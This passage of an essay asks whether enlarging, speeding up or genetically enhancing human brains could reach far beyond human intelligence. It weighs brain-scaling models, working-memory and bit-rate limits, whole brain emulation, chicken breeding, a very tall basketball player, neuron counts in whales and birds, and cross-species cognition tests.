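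Hofman derived his figure by subtraction. In monkeys, apes and humans, white matter increases faster than the brain as a whole, with an exponent of 1.24, while grey matter increases almost as fast as the brain. Hofman extended both curves to larger brains and subtracted them from total brain volume to find the room left for other structures, such as the cerebellum and brain stem. This remainder peaks at 366 cm³ in a brain of 3,575 cm³, then shrinks until cortex and its wiring fill the whole brain at about 8,750 cm³.

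The subtraction doesn't involve any measure of ability. Hofman assumes that a brain whose other parts are shrinking must be getting worse at combining information. This is plausible, but the decline could begin well before or well after the turning point. The turning point is also very sensitive to the exponent relating white matter to brain size. The primate figure from Ventura-Antunes and colleagues implies an exponent of about 1.16. If we put this into Hofman's curves and keep the same volumes for a human brain, the turning point moves from about 3,600 to about 9,000 cm³. The data can't rule out either exponent, so they don't determine the maximum even to within a factor of two.

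Hofman mentions two other models. One concerns the openings through which axons enter the folds of the cortex. The folds get narrower as the brain grows, and once it exceeds 2,800 cm³, the total area of these openings starts to decrease. The other, by Cochrane and colleagues (1995), uses a brain's connections and signal speed to estimate how much information it can process per second. In this model, the best size is about twice the present one, and the human brain's processing capacity is 20% to 30% below the optimum. The best possible brain of human design would then process only 25% to 43% more information than ours.

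These models support the capacity claim more directly than the evolutionary argument does. They allow for brains just beyond the human range but don't appear to leave much room for drastically transhuman ones. However, none of them provides a way to convert its results into ability. Hofman gives 420 grams for a chimpanzee's brain and 1,350 grams for a human's, which is about 3.2 times as heavy. His maximum would allow the human brain to grow by almost as large a factor again.

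### The dispute over brain efficiency

A separate dispute concerns how close the brain is to the physical limits of efficiency. In a 2021 essay on AI forecasting, Yudkowsky claimed that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, argued in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) that the brain was close to the practical limits.

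The thermodynamic limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses passed on one signal per second, the brain's 15 watts would amount to 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, about 50 million times the minimum. The ratio could be much smaller if we assumed more signals or counted each signal as processing many bits.

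Cannell's main objection was that this minimum is the wrong standard. It applies to erasing a single bit slowly, with no allowance for reliability. A synapse also does something closer to multiplying than to flipping a switch, so a digital circuit would need many steps to match it. And in his account, much of the energy goes into moving signals along wires, which the minimum leaves out. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, was among the readers who disputed the part about wires. He pointed out that ordinary cables can carry signals a given distance with far less energy than Cannell's formula allowed, so the formula couldn't be a law of physics. Cannell is right that half a million is a poor estimate of how much engineers could improve on the brain in practice. But Byrnes's objection shows that the energy needed to send a signal depends on what the wire is made of, and axons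 are slow and use a lot of energy.

Neither side's answer would limit how capable a mind can be. Efficiency measures how much work a brain does per watt, and a mind can also do more work by using more watts. If Cannell is entirely right and a computer needs a thousand times as much energy as a brain to do the same work, it would use 15 kilowatts, which costs $1.50 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be affordable for a mind that does useful work, and a small power station could supply thousands of such minds. Efficiency matters much more for an enlarged biological brain, which has to get all its energy from one body.

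### Limits that more neurons might not lift

Some limits on human thought seem to have little to do with the number of neurons. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on how to restrict machines to human levels of performance, lists several. People can hold only a few things in mind at once. They miss some images shown in quick succession, and they are slow to start a second action while still busy with the first. The time they take to choose also increases in proportion to the information involved, so they pick more slowly from eight equally likely options (three bits) than from four (two bits).

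The best-known of these limits is the capacity of working memory, which the psychologist George Miller put at about seven items in 1956. Nelson Cowan lowered this estimate in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), which reviewed experiments that prevented people from silently repeating or grouping the items. Most adults could then hold only about four.

If the limit comes from the timing of brain activity, adding neurons won't raise it. In a model John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed in 1995, each item is a group of neurons that fire together. The groups fire one after another, one on each beat of a fast rhythm of about 40 beats a second, and the sequence repeats with each beat of a slower rhythm. The number of items that fit is therefore the fast rate divided by the slow one. A slow rhythm of six beats a second leaves room for six or seven items, the number Lisman and Idiart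 wanted to explain, while one of ten beats a second leaves room for Cowan's four. Doubling the neurons in every group might make each item more detailed but wouldn't make room for another. Larger brains don't seem to make room by changing their rhythms either. György Buzsáki and colleagues argued in 2013 that brain rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals of very different sizes.

Other theories treat working memory as a limited resource that all the items share, so each gets less precise as more are added. On those theories, extra neurons could reduce the noise and let a person hold more. Psychologists haven't settled which explanation is right. People can also get around the limit. A chess master remembers a familiar arrangement of pieces as one item, and anyone can write things down. So although the limit of four constrains thinking, it hasn't stopped people from understanding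 things with thousands of parts.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit of information because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks such as solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and memorising packs of cards. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second. They concluded that a direct link from brain to computer wouldn't let a person communicate much faster than speech does, which weakens the case for raising intelligence with implants.

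Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate of 10 bits per second omits most of what the brain does to control the body. Someone who trips and recovers makes many rapid adjustments to many muscles without thinking about them. This is a good objection to the figure as an estimate for the whole brain, but the limit on deliberate thought stays roughly the same. A more serious problem for the capacity claim is that bits per second don't measure how good an idea is, so two minds could have the same rate of output and very different abilities. A mathematician who thinks for a week and writes down one new line of proof has an output far below 10 bits per second.

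### Universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. His argument builds on the result from computer science that a simple computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that a more complicated one can. If an explanation is something a mind can work through step by step, then a human with enough time and memory could follow any explanation that a superintelligence could. The superintelligence's only advantages would then be speed and memory, and people can add to both with computers. Deutsch doesn't think this applies to dogs, so he could accept Vinge's point about a fast dog's mind while denying that humans are in a similar position.

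If Deutsch is right, there is no absolute limit on what a mind built like a human's could understand. But "enough time" can be extremely long. Suppose a person with a pencil does one step of a computer's work every ten seconds. The person would need about 317 years to do what a computer that performs a billion steps a second does in one second. The person and the computer can compute all the same things, yet nobody would call them equally capable. A person can also carry out the steps without understanding them. Someone could work out a chess program's moves by hand and win without ever seeing why the moves were good.

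More speed helps with some problems much more than others. If the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each extra part, a mind that runs a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time. A better method might solve the same problem in an afternoon. The capacity claim therefore depends on how long a human mind would take to find the better method, and universality does not determine that. Universality rules out the most extreme version of the claim, but not a version with the same practical consequences, in which some discoveries would take a human mind millions of years.

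### What an emulation would leave behind

Skull size and the need for cooling by blood don't limit a whole brain emulation. The physical limits on axons don't apply either, because the delay between two simulated neurons is a number in a program. An operator could double the simulated grey matter without changing any of the delays. The operator could also remove the random noise of ion channels, though some of the brain's processes may depend on it. Hofman's maximum wouldn't apply, since simulated cortex doesn't take space from a simulated brain stem.

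Signals in a computer also take time to travel. At 10,000 times human speed, one millisecond of brain time lasts a ten-millionth of a second, in which light travels only 30 metres. An emulation running at that speed on a computer much more than 30 metres across couldn't deliver all of its fastest signals on time. A larger mind would need to run more slowly or fit into a smaller machine. Biological brains face the same trade-off between size and delay, but in computers it becomes a problem only at far higher speeds.

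An accurate emulation would copy the brain's processing limits too. It would still hold about four items in mind and do one deliberate task at a time. If it ran 10,000 times faster than a brain, it would produce 100,000 bits per second of our time, but still only 10 per second of its own. If Lisman and Idiart are right, an operator might add memory slots by slowing one simulated rhythm or speeding up another. But many other processes depend on the same rhythms, so the change could disturb them, as we would expect from the evolutionary argument. If that happened, the operator could restore a saved copy and try again.

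## The analogies used for and against the hypothesis

Nobody has an enlarged human brain or an emulation to experiment on, so people on both sides often argue from things that do exist, such as chickens, dogs and a basketball player. To be more than an illustration, an analogy has to share some relation with the human case, such as more of a certain part producing more of a certain ability. We also need to know which difference between the two cases could break that relation, and what observation would show whether it does.

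### Extendible methods

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it and the improvements yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Whole brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because once a copy behaves like the original, making it more accurate won't make it smarter. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

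In these terms, the capacity claim is that enlarging or speeding up a human brain stops being an extendible method slightly above the human level. This could happen even if every improvement worked. Chalmers considers a case where a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the total increase never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers saw little reason to think humans are at or near a peak of possible intelligence. But he expected brains with a biological core to be limited in speed, and thought they might well be limited by their architecture. He therefore thought enhancing them would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of minds designs a more intelligent one.

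### From ape to human

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge's best analogy for the arrival of superhuman minds was the rise of humankind. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection does, he wrote, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Supporters of enhancement can argue more specifically that evolution turned an ape into a human largely by enlarging a brain with the same basic plan, so enlarging it again might produce another leap in intelligence.

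In this analogy, more brain tissue of the same kind produces new kinds of thought. The analogy could fail for two reasons. Selection readjusted the other parts of the brain as it grew, so the change was never only in size. Humans also have language and culture, which let each generation build on what earlier ones worked out, and this must explain some of the gap between a physicist and a chimpanzee.

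We could check whether a human brain has the number and arrangement of neurons expected in an ape brain of the same size. If it does, enlargement probably explains much of why humans are more intelligent than apes. But this would only show that the ape's design had room to improve a few million years ago, and humans may since have used up most of that room.

### Broiler chickens

In *How to Make Superbabies*, GeneSmith and kman (2025) use chicken breeding to argue that gene editing could take people far beyond the present human range. The two co-founded a company that works on editing embryos. They claim that breeders have made chickens about 40 SDs heavier than their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, mostly by combining existing genetic variants rather than waiting for new mutations. They compare this to making a human 14 feet tall.

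The best growth data come from Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), who raised three strains of chicken on the same feed. Breeders had stopped selecting one strain in 1957 and another in 1978, while the third was a commercial broiler (a chicken bred for meat) from 2005. According to the University of Alberta, the birds weighed an average of 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams after 56 days. In the researchers' growth model, the standard deviation for the 1957 birds was about 18% of their average weight, so the 2005 birds were about 20 standard deviations heavier than the 1957 birds.

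The figure of 40 SDs is measured from the junglefowl, so we can check it by working out what a junglefowl would have to weigh. If wild birds also had an SD of 18%, a bird 40 SDs above their average would be 1 + 40 × 0.18 = 8.2 times as heavy as the average. A mature 2005 broiler weighs 7.1 kg in the growth model, so the wild bird would weigh about 870 grams. That is realistic for a junglefowl, so the claim is roughly right.

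However, the number of SDs depends heavily on how we count. The figure of 40 treats each SD as a fixed amount of about 160 grams. If each step instead adds 18% to the weight reached so far, the same increase takes only about 13 steps. The comparison to a 14-foot human also overstates the increase in weight. A man of that height with ordinary proportions would be about 14 times as heavy as an average man, but breeders multiplied chickens' weight by only 8.2. The same increase would make a man just under 12 feet tall.

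We can weigh chickens and see that 40 SDs and 13 steps describe the same change, but we can't do this with IQ scores because they are only ranks. The physicist Stephen Hsu also cites the broilers, in Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, to suggest that people could one day have IQs above 1,000. He admits that it isn't at all clear whether scores would mean anything in that range.

A chicken-breeding experiment also supports the claim that existing variants can produce very large changes. Uppsala University's *Researchers focus on the genetics of rapidly growing chickens* (2017) describes how breeders started from one population and selected for high weight in one line and low weight in the other. At eight weeks, birds from the heavy line now weigh 15 times as much as birds from the light line. Part of this difference comes from making the light line smaller, so the heavy line's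 weight increased less than fifteenfold.

The chickens' size also harmed their health. Works in Progress' *Notes on Progress* describes birds with leg defects that leave them unable to walk, and hearts that fail partly because they are too weak for such a large body. Geometry explains some of the strain on the legs. If a bird becomes 4.6 times as heavy with the same proportions, the cross-section of its leg bones increases only about 2.8 times, so each square centimetre of bone carries about two-thirds more weight. In both the 1957 and 2005 strains, heart weight rose roughly with the three-quarter power of body weight, so a bird 4.6 times as heavy would have a heart only about 3.2 times as heavy.

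The evolutionary argument predicts this kind of mismatch, but the birds still got heavier. GeneSmith and kman reply that breeders accepted poor health because they cared about it only as far as it affected productivity, and that people would choose differently for their children. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much weight breeders would have had to give up to keep the birds healthy. A line selected equally hard for weight and health would show this. The two writers also concede that breeders could check their results over many generations, so they think the first enhanced humans shouldn't go much beyond natural human variation.

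### Shawn Bradley

A healthy human outlier avoids some of these problems. Shawn Bradley, who played professional basketball for 12 years, is 2.29 metres tall. Many extremely tall people have a rare genetic disorder or a tumour of the pituitary gland, which produces growth hormone. Bradley has neither, according to Brigham Young University, where he once played and where researchers later studied his genes.

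*Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height* (Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues, 2018) puts the man it studied 8.6 SDs above the average American man, using an SD of about 6 cm. With an SD of 7.5 cm, which is closer to the usual figure for American men, he is about seven SDs above average. Even that, like an IQ of 205, should be too rare to exist if height followed a bell curve exactly, so very tall people must be more common than the curve predicts. The number of SDs can therefore be misleading at the extremes, even for a trait we can measure directly.

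The researchers calculated Bradley's polygenic score for height, which predicts height by summing the small effects of 2,910 genetic variants. His score was 4.2 SDs above the mean and higher than that of any of the 1,020 people they compared him with. They had expected to find rare mutations but found none. Instead, he had an unusual combination of common variants. He carried two copies of a height-increasing variant at 465 places in his genome and two copies of a height-decreasing one at only 267.

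A score of 4.2 SDs is close to what we would expect if the effects of the variants add up. In larger studies, a similar number of variants accounted for about 22% of the variation in height. If the variants in Bradley's score accounted for as much, we would expect a man 8.6 SDs above average in height to score √0.22 × 8.6, or about 4.0 SDs.

There is good reason to doubt that the score was so informative. Among 407 other people whose heights the researchers knew, its correlation with height was only 0.06, too weak to distinguish from chance. It also predicted that Bradley would be about 1 cm taller than average, but he is 52 cm taller. The researchers may have made the variants' effects too small, since their largest is 0.19 mm, while BYU describes the variants as changing height by a millimetre or two. But scaling them all up wouldn't improve the correlation.

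Bradley is still some evidence that common variants can combine to produce an extreme result in a healthy person. It is less clear whether this applies to intelligence. An extra centimetre of leg makes someone taller regardless of how the rest of the body works, while a change in one part of the brain may help only if other parts can use it. The researchers chose Bradley because he was extremely tall and healthy, so we can't learn from his case how often people with similar genes become ill. A better test would be to follow many people with very high polygenic scores for intelligence and check whether their ability and health held up as the scores rose. Since Bradley is one of the tallest people on record but not the tallest, he is evidence about the top of the human range, not beyond it.

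### Giraffes and cheetahs

One critic of the chicken argument said that breeding a taller giraffe or a faster cheetah would be more convincing. Wild junglefowl presumably had little to gain from weighing seven kilograms, so natural selection had left breeders plenty of room to increase their weight. Giraffes and cheetahs gained a great deal from height and speed, so selection may already have made the easy improvements. If the same is true of human intelligence, the chickens are weak evidence that it could be increased far beyond its current range.

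The two animals could face different limits, though. A cheetah may already run about as fast as its muscles and bones allow, so no breeder could make it much faster. A giraffe's height may instead be the one that left the most descendants, given the difficulty of pumping blood up a long neck and bending down to drink. A breeder who provided food, water and a vet might then get a taller giraffe. The capacity claim requires intelligence to be like the cheetah's speed, but Algernon's law would be equally true in either case.

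Nobody has bred giraffes for height or cheetahs for speed, so the analogy depends on a guess about what would happen if someone did. A slow response to breeding also wouldn't prove that a trait was near its limit. Cattle, for example, have changed less than chickens because a cow may have one calf a year while a hen can have 120 chicks, according to the University of Alberta. To find a limit, a breeder would have to select equally strongly in every generation and see whether the gains got smaller.

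### The fast dog mind

Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed would ever produce a human insight, but he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the mind first. His example is therefore an argument that speeding up an unchanged design is not enough. It does not address size, and it leaves open the possibility of reaching much higher ability through a series of alterations.

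On Chalmers's definitions, speed alone never counts as greater intelligence, so the question is whether some insights would remain out of reach however long a mind had. For a dog, some presumably would. Extra time brings humans new insights in a way that it doesn't for dogs, because humans can write down a result, check it and build on it later. People with much the same brains went from inventing writing to quantum mechanics in about 5,000 years, while dogs made no comparable progress.

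This doesn't prove that one fast human mind could do the same. Human history involved billions of people who could notice what others had missed, and it doesn't show whether some later discovery will be beyond minds like ours. Vinge also expected that a human-like mind thinking a million times faster than ours would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Two weeks at that speed is about 38,000 years of experience, so burning out would be a failure of stability more than of capacity. Running a fast emulation of a good scientist on problems no one else has solved would test both whether one mind could do the same and whether it would burn out.

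### The hill near the present design

Another analogy treats possible brain designs as places on a map, with better designs on higher ground. On this map, the local optimum in Yudkowsky's argument for Algernon's law is the top of a hill, and any much better design lies across a valley. Chalmers mentions a version of this as a possible objection to his own argument, since there might be no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones.

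The analogy is ambiguous because the height of the ground can represent either fitness or ability. At the top of a smooth fitness hill, the slope of fitness is zero in every direction, but the slope of ability would be zero there only by coincidence, or if fitness depended on nothing but ability. So some small changes should still increase ability, even if evolution has found the design with the highest fitness nearby.

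These changes can also add ability with little loss of fitness. As with moving resources between abilities, the loss near the fitness peak grows roughly with the square of the step, while the gain in ability grows only in proportion to it. Suppose a step adds 10 points of ability and reduces a person's expected number of descendants by 5%. A step one-fifth as long would add two points and reduce that number by only 0.2%.

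This reasoning assumes that the ground is smooth. If the effect of each genetic change depends strongly on which others a person has, the ground could be full of small pits and ridges that block the way. The reasoning also doesn't show how far ability would keep rising, since ability has its own hill and the top might be close. We could better locate the top by measuring how much each change adds in a series that takes people beyond the present human range.

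### How near the limit selection had come

Most of these analogies differ in how close they imply past selection had already brought intelligence to the limit of the human design. If selection had kept it well below that limit, as it presumably did with the weight of junglefowl, removing the old restrictions could allow a large increase. If selection had already pushed it nearly to the limit, enhancement would soon stall. The step from ape to human supports both sides, because it shows that the design once had a lot of room and that selection used some of it.

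People differ considerably in intelligence, partly for genetic reasons, which suggests that selection didn't make every easy improvement. A sceptic can reply that these differences are small compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that cheetahs presumably differ in speed too.

The two sides are sometimes closer than the talk of 40 SDs suggests. In a forum discussion of the chicken argument, one sceptic supposed that the best combination of genes might be only about three SDs from the present average. A supporter thought much larger gains were likely, but allowed that progress might stall at around five. Both of these cautious estimates are within the human range, because on a bell curve about one person in 3.5 million, or more than 2,000 people alive today, is at least five SDs above the mean.

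We can't tell from the analogies who is right about intelligence beyond the human range. The ape, the chickens and Bradley show that biological designs can sometimes stretch a long way, so there need not be a limit just above the present human level. The cheetah, the dog and the hill illustrate why stretching might fail, so there could still be such a limit. Counts of neurons in ape and human brains and experiments that breed fish for larger brains give more direct evidence, because they concern how brains relate to ability.

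## Comparisons of brains and abilities across species

The step from ape to human is good evidence for the benefits of enlarging a brain only if the human brain is mainly a larger ape brain and not a new design. Neuroscientists can partly test this by counting neurons.

### Counting neurons

Brain size is an unreliable guide to the number of neurons, because some animals have larger and more widely spaced neurons than others. Researchers traditionally count neurons by stereology, in which they count those inside small frames on thin slices of tissue and scale the result up to the whole brain. In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the steps. Researchers dissolve the tissue in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact, and shake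 the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They then count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and use that count to calculate the total number of cells. To find what fraction are neurons, they use an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of nearly all neurons but not to those of other cells.

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues used this method on the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for primates, in which brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power of 1.13. For a primate brain of 1,460 grams, the formula gives about 78 billion neurons, within about 10% of the human count. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, concluded that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate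 brains and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons.

The fit is worse for the cortex. A second formula in the minke whale paper predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a primate brain of human size, but people have about 16.3 billion, a third fewer. So in the cortex, which is probably the most important part for reasoning, the human brain is only roughly a scaled-up primate brain. The shortfall might mean that neurons become sparser in the largest primate brains, though a single species at the top of the range isn't enough to establish this. If they do, enlarging the brain further would add fewer neurons than the formula predicts.

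Primates have an advantage over other mammals, whose cortical neurons spread out a great deal as the cortex grows. Doubling the number of cortical neurons takes about 2.1 times as much cortex in primates and about three times as much in other mammals. A brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 6 kilograms if it followed the formula for other mammals.

A chimpanzee has six to seven billion cortical neurons, and a human has about 2.5 times as many. If this difference alone explains the gap in ability, and another 2.5-fold increase would have as large an effect, a drastically transhuman brain would need about 41 billion cortical neurons. By the primate formula, it would weigh about 4.1 kilograms. A brain of that weight would be somewhat larger than 3,500 cm³, the volume at which Hofman expected the human brain to reach its greatest capacity.

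However, the human brain may differ from other apes' brains in more than scale. Humans have some genes that other apes lack. Discover Magazine's *The Long Journey to Complex Thought* argues that the human brain isn't just an enlarged chimpanzee brain, because some regions expanded more than others. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) answer this kind of objection in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, arguing that the large human frontal lobes continue a trend that began in an ancestor we share with other apes. If they are right, uneven growth is part of scaling up a primate brain, and anyone who wanted to enlarge a human brain would have to enlarge its regions by different amounts.

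### Elephants, whales and birds

Other animals provide a harder test of whether neuron count explains ability. The table lists the number of neurons in the cortex or, for birds, in the pallium, the corresponding part of the forebrain.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 g | 37.2 billion (disputed) |
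| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion (12.8 billion by stereology) |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |

An elephant's brain is three times as heavy as ours and has about three times as many neurons. But it has about 45 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, for every one in the cortex. The number of neurons therefore explains why humans are more capable than elephants only if we leave out the cerebellum. One reason to leave it out is that the cortex seems to do most of the planning and reasoning. Still, researchers chose to count neurons in the cortex knowing that this count ranks humans above elephants.

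Pilot whales would be a serious counterexample to the idea that more cortical neurons mean greater ability, if the published count is right. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology on the brains of ten long-finned pilot whales killed in a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. This was almost twice the figure stereology gives for humans. They concluded that neuron counts are a poor guide to differences in ability between orders of mammals.

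Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the count is far too high. Whales descend from hoofed mammals, and the formula for that group predicts about 3.5 billion cortical neurons in a 3,600-gram brain. To test the formula, they dissolved half the brain of a minke whale and found the equivalent of 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex. Stereology had given 12.8 billion for the same species.

They blame the difference on undersampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, and Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198. But small random samples mainly add random error, and counting 198 neurons gives an error of about 7%, far too little to explain a tenfold difference. The estimates for all ten pilot whales also fell between 29 and 46 billion. Uneven density doesn't easily explain the difference either. If the minke whale's entire cortical grey matter had been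 as dense as its densest block, it would still have had only about 5 billion neurons.

So at least one of the methods probably has a systematic error in whales. I find the lower count more believable, because it is based on tissue from the whole cortex and is consistent with counts from the whale's relatives. A failed antibody could have made the count too low, but the same antibody gave a count of 54 billion neurons in the cerebellum, about as many as expected. But the lower count comes from one animal, and Herculano-Houzel, one of the researchers, has argued for years that cortical neurons explain ability. The team preserved the other half of the brain, so someone could count its neurons by stereology and compare the results.

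In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) examined 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds (which include crows and ravens) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016), a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, even though its brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

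Birds' brains also have a different layout from mammals'. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* notes that birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and that a bird's pallium consists of clusters of neurons, without the layers of a mammal's cortex. The circuits can still be similar. *NSF Workshop Report*, from a workshop in March 2025, describes evidence that birds' sensory areas contain columns that process information much as columns in the cortex do. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how such circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The neurons formed at different times and in different places in each species, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately.

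Complex thought therefore doesn't require a mammal's brain. This gives some reason to hope that a better mind could be built with another design, but it doesn't show how far the human design can go.

### Giving different species the same tests

Neuron counts bear on the capacity claim only if they help predict ability. In *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates* (2007), the psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues looked for the anatomical measure that best predicted ratings of general ability for 24 genera of primates. The ratings were based on earlier experiments with tasks such as using tools and reaching around obstacles. Absolute brain size was the best predictor, while brain size relative to body size, which many researchers had preferred, was a poor one.

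Pooled experiments can mislead because laboratories test animals in different ways. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, the animal watched an experimenter hide food in the same container several times and then move it to another. The animal had to resist searching the old container. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size again predicted performance better than relative size.

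Crows and ravens don't fit this pattern. In 2016, Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, and the birds did about as well as great apes. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the experiment, suggests that the large number of neurons in birds' brains might explain this. That can be only part of the explanation, because a raven has less than a fifth as many pallial neurons as a chimpanzee has cortical ones. Ströckens et al. (2022) propose that the important neurons are those in associative areas, which combine information from different sources. Alternatively, the cylinder task may be too easy to distinguish between able species, since ravens and chimpanzees both make almost no mistakes.

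For *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a broader set of physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a reward or choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating and working out what someone else intended. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape got around 35%.

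The children's lack of an advantage on the physical tasks does not show that humans are better only at social ones, because the children's brains were still developing, while many of the apes were older and some were adults. Adult humans do far better than apes on physical problems too. The apes also had to understand an experimenter of another species, which may have lowered their social scores.

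*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that eight hand-raised ravens did about as well as great apes on the same kind of test. If ravens can match apes on such a wide range of tasks, either the number of neurons matters less than Herculano-Houzel thinks or the tests miss much of what apes can do.

### Three explanations of human intelligence

Cantlon and Piantadosi explain the human advantage by a general increase in information capacity, meaning how much information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. Their theory predicts that other animals should have some success even at skills thought to be uniquely human, that they should do worse than humans on basic tests of memory and learning, and that small increases in capacity should sometimes make entirely new abilities possible. The first two predictions fit a good deal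 of evidence. In one experiment with a puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned solutions with one or two stages from others, but only the children, who were three to four years old, learned the three-stage solution.

An example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition* illustrates the third prediction. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal has to remember at least four items. If its memory grows from three items to four, it gains an entirely new ability without any change in its design.

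Their biological explanation is less convincing. They attribute the extra capacity to denser neurons in the human cortex, but the human advantage is in the total number of cortical neurons, not their density. The table gives about 14 million cortical neurons per gram of brain for a chimpanzee and 11 million for a human.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli gave a different explanation in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They accepted that animals can learn relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another. But they argued that only humans can see that two situations share a structure when the things in them look nothing alike, as when someone compares an atom to the solar system. On this view, humans evolved a new system for representing relations, and most other distinctively human abilities depend on it.

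Cantlon and Piantadosi object that no single ability of this kind could explain skills as different as language, mathematics and toolmaking, and they point to other primates' partial success on relational tasks. The disagreement is over whether an ape that solves a simple analogy has a weaker form of the human ability or uses a trick that works only for simple cases. Researchers could test this by making the problems gradually harder. If apes lack only capacity, they should fail as the number of items to remember grows, but if they lack the ability, they should fail as soon as the trick stops working, even with few items.

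The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts much less weight on the individual brain. He argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations, as Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that builds on his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, gives the example of Arctic explorers who starved where the Inuit lived comfortably, because they had never learned to build igloos or hunt the local animals. The post also claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence.

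Culture may explain most of the difference between a physicist and a hunter-gatherer, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between humans and other apes, because a brain has to be able to absorb culture. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their infant son. Over the next nine months, she was ahead of him on some tasks at first but never learned to speak. A chimpanzee's vocal tract is part of the reason, but apes taught sign language have also acquired little or no grammar.

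The explanations can also overlap. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed (2021) describe the subject as poorly understood and suggest that humans may be unique in their particular combination of abilities, even if each ability exists in some other species. None of the three explanations was meant to predict what a larger human brain would do, but each has implications for it.

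| Explanation | Main change from ape to human | Likely result of a still larger human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Information capacity | The brain could hold and share more information | More complex patterns become thinkable, including some that no human has noticed |
| A new ability | The brain gained a system for abstract relations | It reasons better with the same system but may gain no further new ability |
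| Cultural accumulation | People could build on what others had learned | One person learns faster but gains much more in a society of similar people |

The first row counts most strongly against the capacity claim, because it implies that a larger brain would keep gaining new abilities. But this holds only if extra neurons increase capacity, and they might not if the brain's rhythms limit working memory. People can also write down a pattern that is too long to remember, so the next increase might help less than an ape's step from three items to four. The second row's implications depend on how the new system evolved. If it appeared once an ape's brain had enough neurons, more neurons might produce another one, but if it needed special genes, more neurons probably wouldn't be enough.

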